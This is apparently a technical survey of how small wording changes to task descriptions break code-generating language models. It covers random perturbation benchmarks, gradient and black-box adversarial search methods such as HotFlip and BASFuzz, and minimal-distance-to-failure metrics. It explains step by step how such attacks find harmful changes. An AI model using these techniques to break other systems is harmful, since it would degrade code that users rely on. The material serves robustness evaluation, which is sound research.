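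The sample appears to cover all of ReCode's changes, including blank lines and tabs, which can hardly alter a task. The changes to docstrings may therefore preserve meaning less than 90% of the time. The published synonym example reads "words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain", which could leave a reader unsure what the task is.

A 90% rating is also weak support for a score that a single bad version can decide, because small error rates add up across versions, as they do in a search over many candidates. If each of 38 versions independently had a 1% chance of altering the task, the chance of at least one altered version would be 32%. At 10%, it would be 98%. A program that correctly follows a slightly altered description may still pass the original tests, but some of the 29 tasks that CodeGen-16B-mono appears to have lost may reflect errors in the benchmark rather than in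 the model.

### NLPerturbator: asking programmers which changes occur

Chen and colleagues objected that earlier tests relied on random changes that may never happen in practice. They drew 25 categories of changes from 43 papers on the robustness of language models and from their own experience, then showed programmers an example of each and asked whether it could really occur. They counted only the answers from the 52 of 57 respondents who had used language models to write code.

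Eighteen categories passed, with support ranging from 96.2% for replacing a word with a synonym to 50.0% for repeating a word or swapping two neighbouring words. The seven that failed included scrambled letters ("rrveese" for "reverse"), a random symbol inside a word ("func!ion") and a synonym added after a word, which is one of ReCode's ten changes. Most respondents (86.5%) also thought several kinds of change could occur together, so Chen and colleagues added the three most frequently suggested pairs, such as a missing letter with a keyboard typo.

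Comments from the survey also shaped the changes. One respondent remarked that people repeat short words, as in "to to", so the software repeats only words of up to three letters. The researchers found respondents largely through their contacts in companies and research institutions, and the respondents judged only whether a change can occur. The survey results can therefore be used to rule out implausible changes, but they don't provide the weights needed to estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure.

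Two of the researchers then inspected every changed prompt and repaired the bad ones by hand. The automatic synonyms needed the most work, with only 21.3% looking natural on HumanEval and 41.2% on MBPP. In one task about odd numbers, the software had replaced "odd" with "queer". ReCode uses the same dictionary without such repairs, so many of its synonyms probably have the same fault. The automatic paraphraser often changed too little. On HumanEval, only about half of its outputs were real rewordings, and in one case it had just deleted "the" and a full stop.

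The experiment covered six open models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote 15 programs per prompt, and the score was ordinary pass@1, averaged over the programs. Across all categories and models, the average score fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP.

The paper's abstract reports a larger decrease, "4.8% to 6.1% on average", but that range covers only the change from a command to a question and is relative to the original score. This category lowered pass@1 from 31.8% to 30.3% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 44.2% on MBPP. Over all categories, the relative decreases are about 2.8% on HumanEval and 1.9% on MBPP. The published averages for synonyms, 18.3% and 27.7%, are misprints; the six models' scores average 31.2% and 46.3%.

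Individual failures could still be severe. When "Write a python function" became "Can you write a python function" in a task about odd numbers, the model WizardCoder swapped `True` and `False`. In a task to count different characters regardless of case, a repeated "it" led StarCoder to leave out the conversion to lower case.

### One model, two verdicts

Both ReCode and NLPerturbator tested InCoder-6B on HumanEval with several of the same types of change. The results hardly look like the same model.

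| Change | ReCode: original → all five versions solved | NLPerturbator: original → average on changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 15.2% → 9.8% | 16.1% → 13.6% |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 15.2% → 10.4% | 16.1% → 15.1% |
| Extra capitals | 15.2% → 9.8% | 16.1% → 16.2% |
| Synonyms | 15.2% → 7.9% | 16.1% → 15.6% |

ReCode's synonyms cut InCoder-6B's score by almost half, while NLPerturbator's cut it by 3%. Three differences between the tests all tend to make ReCode's drop larger. ReCode counts the worst of five versions, while NLPerturbator averages. ReCode also makes heavier changes, such as capitalising about a third of the letters, while the NLPerturbator examples have one extra capital. Finally, only NLPerturbator repaired unnatural prompts. The two studies don't show how much each difference contributes.

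Averages can hide the effect of these changes because gains can cancel losses. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested five models on variants of HumanEval. Typos in the description lowered the average pass@1 of DeepSeek-Coder from 68.0% to 65.4% and that of Llama 3.1 from 57.6% to 57.5%. But the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was about 11 percentage points per variant for both models.

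They took this nonzero second figure as evidence that the variants affect correctness, but it would be above zero even if the wording had no effect. The models wrote ten programs per prompt at temperature 0.8, so their success counts vary by chance. If a model solves a task half the time whatever the wording, the success rates of two batches of ten will differ by about 18 points on average. Running the original description twice would have shown how much of the 11 points was due to chance.

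### Damage as a function of budget

A single score describes only one amount of change. A curve of damage against the perturbation budget shows whether a model fails at the first typo or only when the text is barely readable. A worst-case curve gives, for each budget δ, the share of solved tasks that some valid change within δ can break. It never falls as δ grows, because a larger budget includes every change a smaller one allows. An average-case curve gives the average failure rate for random changes of a given size. It usually rises with size but doesn't have to, since some changes help.

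An early test used AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Its developers added typos to contest problems by swapping neighbouring letters in random English words, as in "midlde" for "middle". They tested a version with one billion parameters that had not been trained on such changes. The share of problems it solved fell roughly in a straight line, from 13.5% without typos to 11.3% with 30, a loss of about a sixth. The median problem was 1,628 characters long, so 30 typos amount to about one every 54 characters.

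AlphaCode wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and the problem counted as solved if any of ten submitted programs was correct. Wang and colleagues consider so many samples unrealistic in practice. Because AlphaCode had many chances to recover, its score can hide a weakness, as pass@k can at a large *k*.

Other changes to the same model's input show why the horizontal axis needs a clear meaning. Replacing seven words with synonyms lowered the solve rate only to 12.5%. Deleting each word with a probability of 40% lowered it to 6.7%, but a description missing that many words may no longer specify the task. In a separate test on one simplified problem, asking for the minimum product of two neighbouring numbers instead of the maximum cut the success rate on the old tests from 17.1% to 0.1%, as it should have, because this tiny edit changed the task.

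Later studies alter the description in a few fixed steps. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) makes five increasingly altered versions of each description to track how performance declines. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* compares changing one character, changing three characters in the same token, and replacing a token. It checks for security flaws rather than failed tests.

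### Code Roulette

Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, raise the share of altered text step by step from 0 to 1. For typos, this rate *r* is the share of characters that they replace with a neighbouring key. For synonyms, it is the share of words replaced. They first generate *n* programs *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>n</sub> from the original description, then *n* programs *c*′<sub>1</sub> to *c*′<sub>n</sub> from altered ones at each rate, and compare every program in one set with every program in the other:

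$$\bar S(r)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{TSED}(c_i,c'_j).$$

TSED compares the syntax trees of two programs, which show how each program's parts nest inside each other. A score of 1 means the structures are identical, and 0 means they are completely different. The experiment used *n* = 5, temperature 0 and four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

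With typos, similarity fell quickly for all four models until about 60% of the characters had changed, then levelled off near 0.3. With synonyms, similarity dropped at a synonym rate of 0.1 and then declined slowly, ending just below 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and staying above 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Paraphrases written by a language model also caused an early drop followed by a slow decline.

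The same rate alters more words with typos than with synonyms. If 10% of characters change at random, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one typo, while a 10% synonym rate changes only 10% of words. At a typo rate of 60%, about 99% of five-letter words contain an error. The requests at the flat end of the typo curve are therefore unreadable, and nobody could write the right program from them, so only the first part of the curve measures robustness.

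Each curve should show the loss relative to its own value at *r* = 0, because similarity differs between models and tasks even before the description changes. With unaltered descriptions, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced programs with a similarity of about 0.9, but the other two models were less consistent even at temperature 0. On 22 open-ended tasks that Paleyes and colleagues wrote, similarity was 0.7 before any change and fell below 0.5 once 10% of the prompt had changed. On 20 recent exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, it fell below 0.5 only after half the prompt had changed. The code was most stable on 20 older exercises, which the models had probably seen in training.

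A model's output can change even when the edit distance between two prompts is 0. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) kept the text of HumanEval prompts identical but split it into unusual tokens, such as "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". OLMo-2 7B solved some tasks only with an unusual split. Ordinary users can't change how a prompt is split without changing its text, but a typo changes both the spelling and the split.

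Code Roulette measures how much the structure of the code changes, and structural similarity, like textual resemblance, is a poor guide to correctness. Paleyes and colleagues state that they did not test correctness, and many of their own tasks have no single right answer. They argue that unpredictable structure is itself a problem because people have to review and maintain the code. That is reasonable, but a fall in similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 does not show how often the code fails.

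### A lower bound on the damage

A failure on a valid random change proves that a harmful change exists within the budget. The share of tasks with such failures is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case damage to the tested tasks, provided that the changes preserve the task and the failures are not due to chance. The bound may be far too low. Suppose that a share *q* of the possible changes to a description break the model. The chance that *s* independent random draws find at least one of them is

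$$1-(1-q)^s.$$

The longer MBPP description has 1,950 variants with one replaced letter. If 20 of them broke a model, *q* would be about 1%. Five random draws would have a 95% chance of missing all 20, and 38 draws would have a 68% chance. An attacker who learns from the model's responses may need far fewer attempts than one who draws at random.

Success on every version is weak evidence of safety. If a model passes all five random versions of a description, *q* could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. To show that *q* is below 1%, the model must pass 299 random versions of each task's description without a failure.

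Random sampling can estimate the average failure rate well, but only for the mixture of changes in the list, and none of these lists records how often people make each mistake. More samples cannot correct a wrong mixture or reveal a weakness to a change that the list leaves out. For example, ReCode's ten docstring changes do not include turning a command into a question, which was the most damaging category on MBPP when Chen and colleagues tested it two years later.

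## Searching for a harmful change with feedback from the model

An attack with feedback uses each response from the model to choose what to try next, so it can find a rare harmful change that a few random tries would probably miss. White-box attacks can use the model's gradients, while black-box attacks can use only its outputs. Researchers developed most of these methods for text classifiers, whose outputs guide the search much more clearly than whether a generated program passes its tests.

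### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a white-box method that many later attacks on text build on. The attacker looks for the swap that most increases the loss *J*, a number that rises as the model gives the correct output a lower probability. Testing each swap would take a separate run of the model, so HotFlip estimates the effects of all swaps from a single gradient.

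Write the token at position *i* as a one-hot vector *x*<sub>i</sub>, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token *a* with token *b* adds −1 in *a*'s place and 1 in *b*'s. Over a short step, a function changes by about the step times its gradient, so

$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

The model uses the one-hot vector to look up the token's embedding *e* in a table. By the chain rule, each derivative above is the dot product of that token's embedding with *g*<sub>i</sub>, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position *i*. The estimate becomes

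$$\Delta J\approx\bigl(e(b)-e(a)\bigr)\cdot g_i .$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (0.4, 0.1) for "find", (0.5, 0.4) for "locate" and (0.1, 0.2) for "get", and the gradient were (1, 2). Replacing "find" with "locate" should change the loss by 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7, and replacing it with "get" should change it by −0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.1, so "locate" looks like the better attack. Ranking every swap at every position this way takes only one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

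The gradient estimate is reliable only for short steps, but swapping one word for another requires a step of fixed length. Suppose that on the straight line from "find" to "locate", the loss changes by 0.7*t* − *t*², where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 0.7, which is all the gradient captures. The loss peaks at *t* = 0.35 and then falls, so at "locate" it is 0.3 lower than at "find", and the swap helps the model. An attacker working on an image could stop at the peak, but no word corresponds to that point. A careful attack therefore runs the model on its best-ranked candidates before accepting one.

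The formula also assumes that all other positions stay the same. That holds for the classifier in the HotFlip experiments, which takes single characters as input. In a code generator, a typo can change the number of tokens, and the formula does not cover such typos.

### Combining several swaps

One swap can alter the effect of another, so HotFlip computes a new gradient after each one. It uses beam search, which extends each partly changed text by one change at every step and keeps the *b* most promising results. Making *r* changes to a text of *L* characters takes about *br* forward and *br* backward passes. Running the model on every possible change instead would take about *brLV* forward passes, where *V* is the size of the alphabet. For three changes to the 51-character MBPP description with a beam of 10, HotFlip needs about 30 forward and 30 backward passes, while testing every change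 needs about 145,000 forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, changing at most 10% of the characters. Beam search made the classifier choose a wrong topic with a confidence of at least 0.9 for more than 90% of the articles. A greedy search, which keeps only the best text at each step, was less effective, particularly at producing confident mistakes. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news to science and technology. The changes hardly affected crowdworkers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the changed ones.

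Replacing whole words succeeded far less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews and allowed a replacement only if it had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and was the same part of speech. They also excluded common function words. Within these limits, they changed the label of only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The models and texts differ between the two experiments, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the limits alone. *OutFlip* (2021) sets similar limits when it applies the same formula to words.

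### An attack on GPT-2

For a generator, the loss has to cover a whole program. If the program's tokens are *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>T</sub> and the description is *x*, the usual choice is

$$J(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\,(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

In 2023 Zhu and Zhang attacked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using a loss computed from the model's scores for each token of the output code. They took the tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. Paul and colleagues call the attack perhaps the only white-box test of adversarial robustness in code generation. They describe a cycle in which the gradient of the loss guides a change to the task description and the model then writes a new program. The cycle repeats until the BLEU score between the new program and the original one meets a stopping rule. *Security of Language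 Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, calls the method M-CGA and says that after several rounds it selects the change with the greatest impact.

Zhu and Zhang changed an average of 1.8 words per description, and the average BLEU score between the original and changed descriptions was 97.90 out of 100. Each isolated replacement in a text of *n* words lowers BLEU by about 2.5/*n* on a scale of 0 to 1, so these averages suggest that the descriptions had roughly 200 words and that the attack changed less than 1% of the words. The syntax trees of the programs generated from the original and changed descriptions differed by an average of 34.20%.

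The reported attack success rate is 64.99%, but it is unclear what this measures. Paul and colleagues count an adversarial example as successful if the program generated from it passes at least one test. Read literally, this counts partly correct programs as successful attacks. "Passes" may be a slip for "fails", since a program is ordinarily considered wrong if it fails one test. The rate also covers all the adversarial examples generated, when it should include only those for tasks that GPT-2 had solved before the attack. Competition problems are hard for such a small model, so many of its programs may already have been wrong. The 64.99% is therefore not good evidence of how often a two-word change breaks a correct program.

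The stopping rule has a problem of its own, because BLEU scores separate correct programs from incorrect ones poorly, as the Codex results showed.

A search guided by the loss can also choose a harmless change over a harmful one. For example, one change might lower the probability of 50 tokens from 0.99 to 0.90 each. The loss rises by 4.8, but at temperature 0 the model still writes the same program. Another change might lower the probability of a single `==` from 0.55 to 0.45 and raise that of `!=` to 0.55. The loss rises by only 0.2, but the program is now wrong.

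### Ranking words without access to the model

A black-box attacker has no gradient, but can find out which words matter by removing them one at a time. If *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the correct label, the importance of word *i* is

$$I_i=s(x)-s(x\text{ without word }i).$$

The attack then works through the words in order of importance. Paul and colleagues describe two well-known examples. DeepWordBug edits characters in the most important words, and PWWS replaces those words with synonyms, one at a time, to reduce the classifier's confidence.

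A greedy attack of this kind on *n* words, with *m* candidates for each of *r* replaced words, takes about 1 + *n* + *rm* queries. For a 10-word description with 10 candidates per word and three replacements, that is 41 queries, compared with 120,000 to test every combination of three replacements. However, two changes that are harmless separately may make the model fail when combined, and a greedy search may discard both. A beam search that keeps five texts at each step would find more such pairs, but needs up to 121 queries.

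Good candidate changes are as important as a good search. *CodeAttack* (2022) applied attacks designed for ordinary language to code, and they made replacements such as "audiences" for `public` and "cancelling" for `void`. *How Important are Good Method Names in Neural Code Generation?* (2022) showed that the function name accompanying a description can also be a target.

*BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines beam search with simulated annealing. Annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search can leave a dead end, but does so less often as the search goes on. BASFuzz also widens the beam while many candidates look equally promising and narrows it when a few stand out. It uses BLEU to guide the search towards small changes in the input that cause large changes in the output.

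The main experiments tested attacks on machine translation. In one example, slightly rewording the request changed a clause that permits someone to end a contract into one that requires them to. On Llama 3 70B, BASFuzz succeeded on 89.1% of the texts, compared with 58.0% for VFA, a rival method. Across all settings, it changed an average of 3.7% of the text. According to Paul and colleagues, it needed 148 to 286 queries per adversarial example, depending on the dataset.

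These results give a rough idea of how long the method would take on programs, though not of how well it would work. In Paul and colleagues' experiments on code generation, one query took about 18 seconds. At that speed, 148 to 286 queries would take 44 to 86 minutes, and attacking all 164 HumanEval tasks one after another would take five to ten days, plus the time needed to run the tests.

### Why a program gives so little guidance

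If a swap lowers a classifier's confidence in the right label from 0.90 to 0.84, the attacker knows that the swap helped, even though the label hasn't changed. With code generation, however, every candidate that leaves the generated program passing all its tests gets the same result, so a greedy search can't rank these candidates and does no better than random sampling.

Xiao and colleagues found that existing search methods designed for language understanding tasks, such as classification, lost between 14% and 85% of their effectiveness when applied to text generation, where the output is open-ended. Text generation at least allows a graded comparison with a reference translation.

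An attacker can try to get a finer signal from a code generator, but each option has a drawback:

- **The share of tests passed.** An MBPP task has three tests, so this share can take only four values.
- **The probability of the original program.** This requires access to token probabilities, and it can fall without any change in correctness.
- **The pass rate over repeated samples.** This measures the right thing, but it is noisy. To distinguish a pass rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 with reasonable confidence takes about 100 programs from each description.

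Noise can also make a harmless change look like a successful attack. Suppose a model solves a task 90% of the time, whatever the wording. If a search tries 40 changes and generates one program from each, the chance that at least one program fails is 98.5%. The search would then report the change behind that failure as a successful attack. A researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with newly generated programs before counting the attack.

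### Searching on one model and testing on another

To avoid the cost and weak signal of searching on the target model, an attacker can search on a different model and then try the result on the target. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) uses GPT-2 to optimise a probability distribution over changed texts, then attacks other classifiers with texts drawn from that distribution. In one of its examples, replacing "loops of worry" with "loops of hell" changed a classifier's judgment of whether one sentence followed from another. A human reader might well change their judgment too, so this example, like any other, needs a check that the meaning was preserved. *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* studies whether white-box attacks on smaller code models transfer to larger ones, but it perturbs code, not task descriptions.

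Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, used six methods from OpenAttack, a toolkit of attacks on language models. They altered each HumanEval and MBPP task description once with each method and gave the results to six code generators. The code generators' answers did not guide the changes, so the experiment tests descriptions produced by search methods, but not a search against the code generators themselves.

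The table gives the relative drop in the share of tasks solved for two of the models.

| Attack | Method | Llama 3 8B, HumanEval | Llama 3 8B, MBPP | CodeGen-2B-mono, HumanEval | CodeGen-2B-mono, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Greedy word replacement | 1.1% | 45.4% | 49.3% | 0.3% |
| SememePSO | Word replacement by particle swarm, a search with many candidates at once | 0% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 0% |
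| FD | Gradient-based word replacement | 0% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 0% |
| TextBugger | Greedy changes to words and characters | 1.1% | 44.7% | 43.3% | 0% |
| HotFlip | Gradient-based changes to words or characters | 0% | 45.9% | 7.5% | 50.8% |
| DeepWordBug | Greedy character changes | 3.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 45.6% |

The pattern of results is hard to believe. Llama 3 appears almost unaffected on HumanEval but fragile on MBPP, while CodeGen-2B-mono shows the reverse for four of the six attacks. Three attacks changed none of CodeGen-2B-mono's outcomes on the 974 MBPP tasks but cut the score of its sister model, CodeGen-2B-multi, by more than half. The altered descriptions may never have reached CodeGen-2B-mono.

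CodeGen-2B-mono's HumanEval drops are also measured from a doubtful baseline. The model solved 21% to 23% of the tasks after five of the six attacks, and the reported drops imply an original score of about 41%. But the study's results for ordinary typos imply an original score of 25%. Some of the study's prompts contain only a description and others also contain part of the solution, which could explain the difference. If the attacked prompts contained only descriptions, the true drops are about 7% to 17%, rather than the reported 43% to 49%.

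Another fault in the HumanEval figures for HotFlip is that those for three of the models probably belong to the experiment on renaming variables in the partial code. All nine published values for these models match that experiment's results, apart from rounding.

Llama 3's losses on MBPP are large and don't show these inconsistencies. ReCode's synonyms lowered the same model's score by only 7.9%. But some of the attacked descriptions may no longer have set the same task. Liu and colleagues inspected a sample of their changes by hand and found that OpenAttack's were more aggressive than ReCode's and sometimes damaged the meaning. They don't say how often, and they kept every changed description in the evaluation. They also noticed that DeepWordBug had replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same to a person but gives the model different tokens.

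Liu and colleagues conclude that changing words does the most damage and changing sentences does the least. Given the faults in the figures, the study is weak evidence for that ranking, and it cannot show how much more harm a guided search does than a random one.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that one method, with its candidates, signal and number of queries, did not find a harmful change. One may still exist. In the HotFlip experiment, greedy search failed on some articles where beam search succeeded, although the classifier and the limit on changed characters were the same. A study that used only greedy search would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

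The conclusion is firmer when the set of possible changes is small enough to test completely. Testing all 1,950 one-letter variants of the longer MBPP description takes just under ten hours at 18 seconds each. If the model always gives the same output for the same input and passes the tests on every variant, no single-letter replacement makes it fail those tests. Testing every variant with two replaced letters would take more than a year.

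For larger sets, two comparisons help show whether the search was at fault. The first is with random sampling that uses the same number of queries. If the guided search finds no more model failures than random sampling does, its signal is probably useless. The second is to gradually increase how much of the description the attack may change. If the attack still fails when it may rewrite most of the description, it is not working, and its failures under a tighter limit are not evidence that the model is robust.

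A black-box search that finds no harmful change in 40 queries is weaker evidence of robustness than one that finds none in 4,000, so a robustness figure needs to be reported with the query limit, the list of candidates and the number of restarts. Paul and colleagues need fewer than 20 queries per task because they test variants in order of distance, but they are looking for the nearest failure among the variants they generate, not the most harmful change within a fixed budget.

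## Finding the smallest change that breaks the program

A search within a fixed budget shows only whether the model fails on each task. With a budget of five words, a model that fails after one replaced word gets the same result as a model that fails only after five. The alternative is to set no budget and measure how much a description has to change before the model fails. Paul and colleagues applied this idea to code generation in November 2026.

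### Distance in place of a budget

The idea of finding the smallest change comes from image classification. *DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness at one image as the size of the smallest change that alters the label, and compares classifiers by the average of this size over all images. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) notes that this average has an advantage over a failure rate because it doesn't depend on how large a change the researcher chose to allow.

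The average size of the smallest harmful change can also mislead. Suppose models A and B each solve five tasks, and the smallest harmful changes are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 words for A and 3 words each time for B. A has the higher average, 4 words against 3, but an attacker who may replace up to two words breaks four of A's programs and none of B's. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) uses two separate measures. "Adversarial frequency" is how often a harmful change exists within a budget, and "adversarial severity" is how close such changes are to the original. The paper describes frequency as the more important measure in most cases.

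The distances for the individual tasks contain both kinds of information. Let *F*(δ) be the share of tasks whose smallest harmful change is at most δ. This is the worst-case curve of damage against budget. If distances are whole numbers of words, the average smallest distance is

$$\sum_{\delta=0}^{\infty}\bigl(1-F(\delta)\bigr).$$

For model A, the sum is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4. Anyone can compute the failure rate for any budget from the separate distances, but not from the average alone.

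A third option is to report results at each distance. *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2024) altered formulas in prompts and reported average robustness at distances 0 to 5. Robustness fell with distance for every model, most slowly for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, which lost an average of 3.45% per unit of distance. These averages don't show the smallest change that causes a failure.

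### Two distances on a line

Paul and colleagues define two distances. Let *x* be the original description, *d* the distance and *X* the set of changed descriptions under study, which they call a scenario. The minimal distance to failure is the distance to the nearest description on which model *M* fails:

$$\Delta(x)=\min\{\,d(x,x') : x'\in X,\ M\text{ fails on }x'\,\}.$$

A changed description is safe if the model succeeds on it and on every description in *X* that is closer to the original. The maximal safe distance is the distance to the farthest safe description:

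$$\nabla(x)=\max\{\,d(x,x') : x'\in X,\ x'\text{ is safe}\,\}.$$

Suppose that *X* contains five changed descriptions, which lie on a line at these distances from the original:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | success | failure | success | failure |
| Safe? | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The minimal distance to failure is 5 and the maximal safe distance is 2. The model succeeds on the description at distance 6, but that description isn't safe because a closer one fails. There are no descriptions between distances 2 and 5, so reporting only the 5 would suggest that the model had also succeeded at distances 3 and 4.

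If the line showed the brightness of a pixel, there would be an input at every distance. If the first failure were at 5, every input at a smaller distance would be safe, however close to 5 it was. The two distances are therefore equal in a continuous space.

The two distances can also be equal for text when descriptions tie. If a sixth description at distance 5 succeeded, it would be safe because no closer one fails, and both distances would be 5. Ties are common when the distance counts replaced words, because every one-word replacement has distance 1.

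Both distances depend on what *X* contains. Paul and colleagues include only descriptions made by replacing some of the original words, so their results don't cover spelling errors, rearranged sentences or translations.

### The ordered search

The search has five steps:

1. **Find neighbours.** For each word, take the *n* nearest words in GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors. For "specified", the first four are "applicable", "parameter", "specifying" and "depending".
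2. **Make variants.** Replace one word with a neighbour, then two words, and so on up to *k* words.
3. **Sort.** Measure the distance from each variant to the original and put the nearest first.
4. **Test in order.** Generate a program from the original and then from each variant, and stop at the first failure. Its distance is the estimate of Δ, and the distance of the last success before it is the estimate of ∇.
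5. **Add variants if necessary.** If the model never fails, make more variants and continue.

On the five-point line, the search tests the descriptions at distances 1, 2 and 5 and then stops.

The search sets the order in which it tries variants before it runs the model, so it needs no gradients, token probabilities or other feedback to choose the next one.

However, the procedure stops only when it finds a failure. If no description in *X* breaks the program, Δ has no value and the task cannot be included in the average. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) had the same problem with text classifiers in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. When their search found no harmful replacement for a word, they recorded the largest possible distance. Paul and colleagues very rarely had to add variants, but the problem would arise much more often with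 a more robust model.

### The experiment on 900 Java tasks

The tasks come from a benchmark of 12,864 Java tasks that Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley presented in *ScenEval* (2024). Of these, 10,500 are questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the rest are exercises from textbooks and a tutorial website. The experiment used 600 exercises and 300 forum questions, so exercises make up two thirds of the sample but less than a fifth of the benchmark.

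Paul and colleagues tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B. They set both *n* and *k* to 5 and obtained an average of 236 variants per task, ranging from 28 to 1,770. They used EvoSuite to automatically generate tests from the variant's program and from the original description's program. They counted a variant as failed if the two programs gave different results on any of these tests.

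They repeated the search with ten measures of distance or similarity: the RoBERTa score, cosine similarity, straight-line distance between embeddings, edit distance in characters and in words, and the overlap scores BLEU, chrF, METEOR, ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

The table gives the average value at the first failure for seven of the ten measures. A higher distance or a lower similarity score means a more robust model, because the description had to change more before the model failed. The last column shows how many of the six pairs of models differ significantly.

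| Measure | Type | Gemini Pro | Codex | Llama 2 | Falcon | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa score | similarity | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 4 |
| Character edits | distance | 11.5 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 2 |
| Straight-line embedding distance | distance | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | similarity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |
| BLEU | similarity | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
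| ROUGE-L | similarity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Word edits | distance | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0 |

The search ran the model only 13 to 17 times per task on average. It is still slow, because each variant takes about 350 seconds, 320 of them for EvoSuite. Fifteen variants take about an hour and a half. At that rate, testing one model on all 900 tasks with one measure would take a single computer 55 days, although the work is easy to divide among several. The number of runs is low partly because these models fail early. A model that withstood every variant would need about 236 runs per task before the search began to add more.

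### One word or three

Paul and colleagues conclude that a model will, on average, write an incorrect program once two to three words are replaced with near neighbours, and will most probably still write a correct one after a smaller change. For nine of the ten measures, the first failing variant contained an average of 2.0 to 2.7 replaced words.

Those nine orderings can test a variant with two replaced words before a variant with one, for example when the two-word variant has a higher RoBERTa score. Only the ordering by word edits tries every available one-word variant before any two-word variant. With that ordering, the average distance at the first failure was about 1.13 words for all four models.

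Every distance is at least 1, so an average of 1.13 means that replacing a single word was enough for the search to record a failure on at least 86% of the tasks. This contradicts the conclusion that models usually withstand changes smaller than two or three words.

A separate count of the replaced words in these variants averages 1.09 for Llama 2 and 1.14 for Falcon, close to the distances, but 1.33 for Gemini Pro and 1.42 for Codex. The two measures should agree, because each replaced word is one word edit. Even at an average of 1.42, more than half of the tasks would fail after one word was replaced.

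### Which models the test separates

Twelve of the 60 comparisons between models were significant after correction for multiple testing. Only the RoBERTa score separated Gemini Pro from all three other models, while word edits and ROUGE-L separated none of the models. Paul and colleagues conclude that the RoBERTa score is the most powerful of the ten measures.

Word edits leave hardly any room for differences between models because almost every task fails at distance 1, the lowest possible value.

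The published figures for the other measures conflict. The significance tests compare the models on the same 900 tasks, so the average difference in a test should equal the difference between the two models' averages. On the RoBERTa score, these figures nearly match for Gemini Pro and Codex, at 0.049 and 0.051. For Codex and Falcon, however, the average difference in the test is 0.007, while the models' averages differ by 0.117. Missing scores for some tasks could explain a small mismatch but are unlikely to explain one this large.

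The error affects the conclusion about the measures. On ROUGE-L, for example, Gemini Pro averages 0.70 and Llama 2 averages 0.81, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. With these averages, ROUGE-L would separate the two models easily, which contradicts the tests, so the averages and the tests can't both be right.

Eight of the 12 significant results concern Codex and Falcon, and these look odd for another reason. The test statistics imply that the difference between the two models' RoBERTa scores has a standard deviation across tasks of only about 0.03, compared with 0.43 for Gemini Pro and Codex. Codex and Falcon would therefore have to fail at almost the same distance on nearly every task, which is hard to believe of two unrelated models, one built for code and the other a small general model. Gemini Pro's lead on the RoBERTa score appears in both sets of figures, so it is the best-supported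 part of the ranking.

### An upper bound on the true distance

Paul and colleagues prove that the search finds the true minimal distance to failure if the variants include every description in the scenario up to the distance of the first failure. They acknowledge that this condition is difficult, if not impossible, to establish and can only be checked informally.

The number of variants shows how far the experiment was from meeting the condition. A description of 17 words, about the average for the exercises, has 17 × 5 = 85 variants with one replaced word and 3,400 with two. With up to five replaced words, the total is

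$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\binom{17}{i}5^i\approx 21\text{ million}.$$

The experiment used an average of 236 variants per task, but at least one task had only 28. If every word has five neighbours, replacing a single word gives 55 variants even for the shortest description in the sample, which has 11 words.

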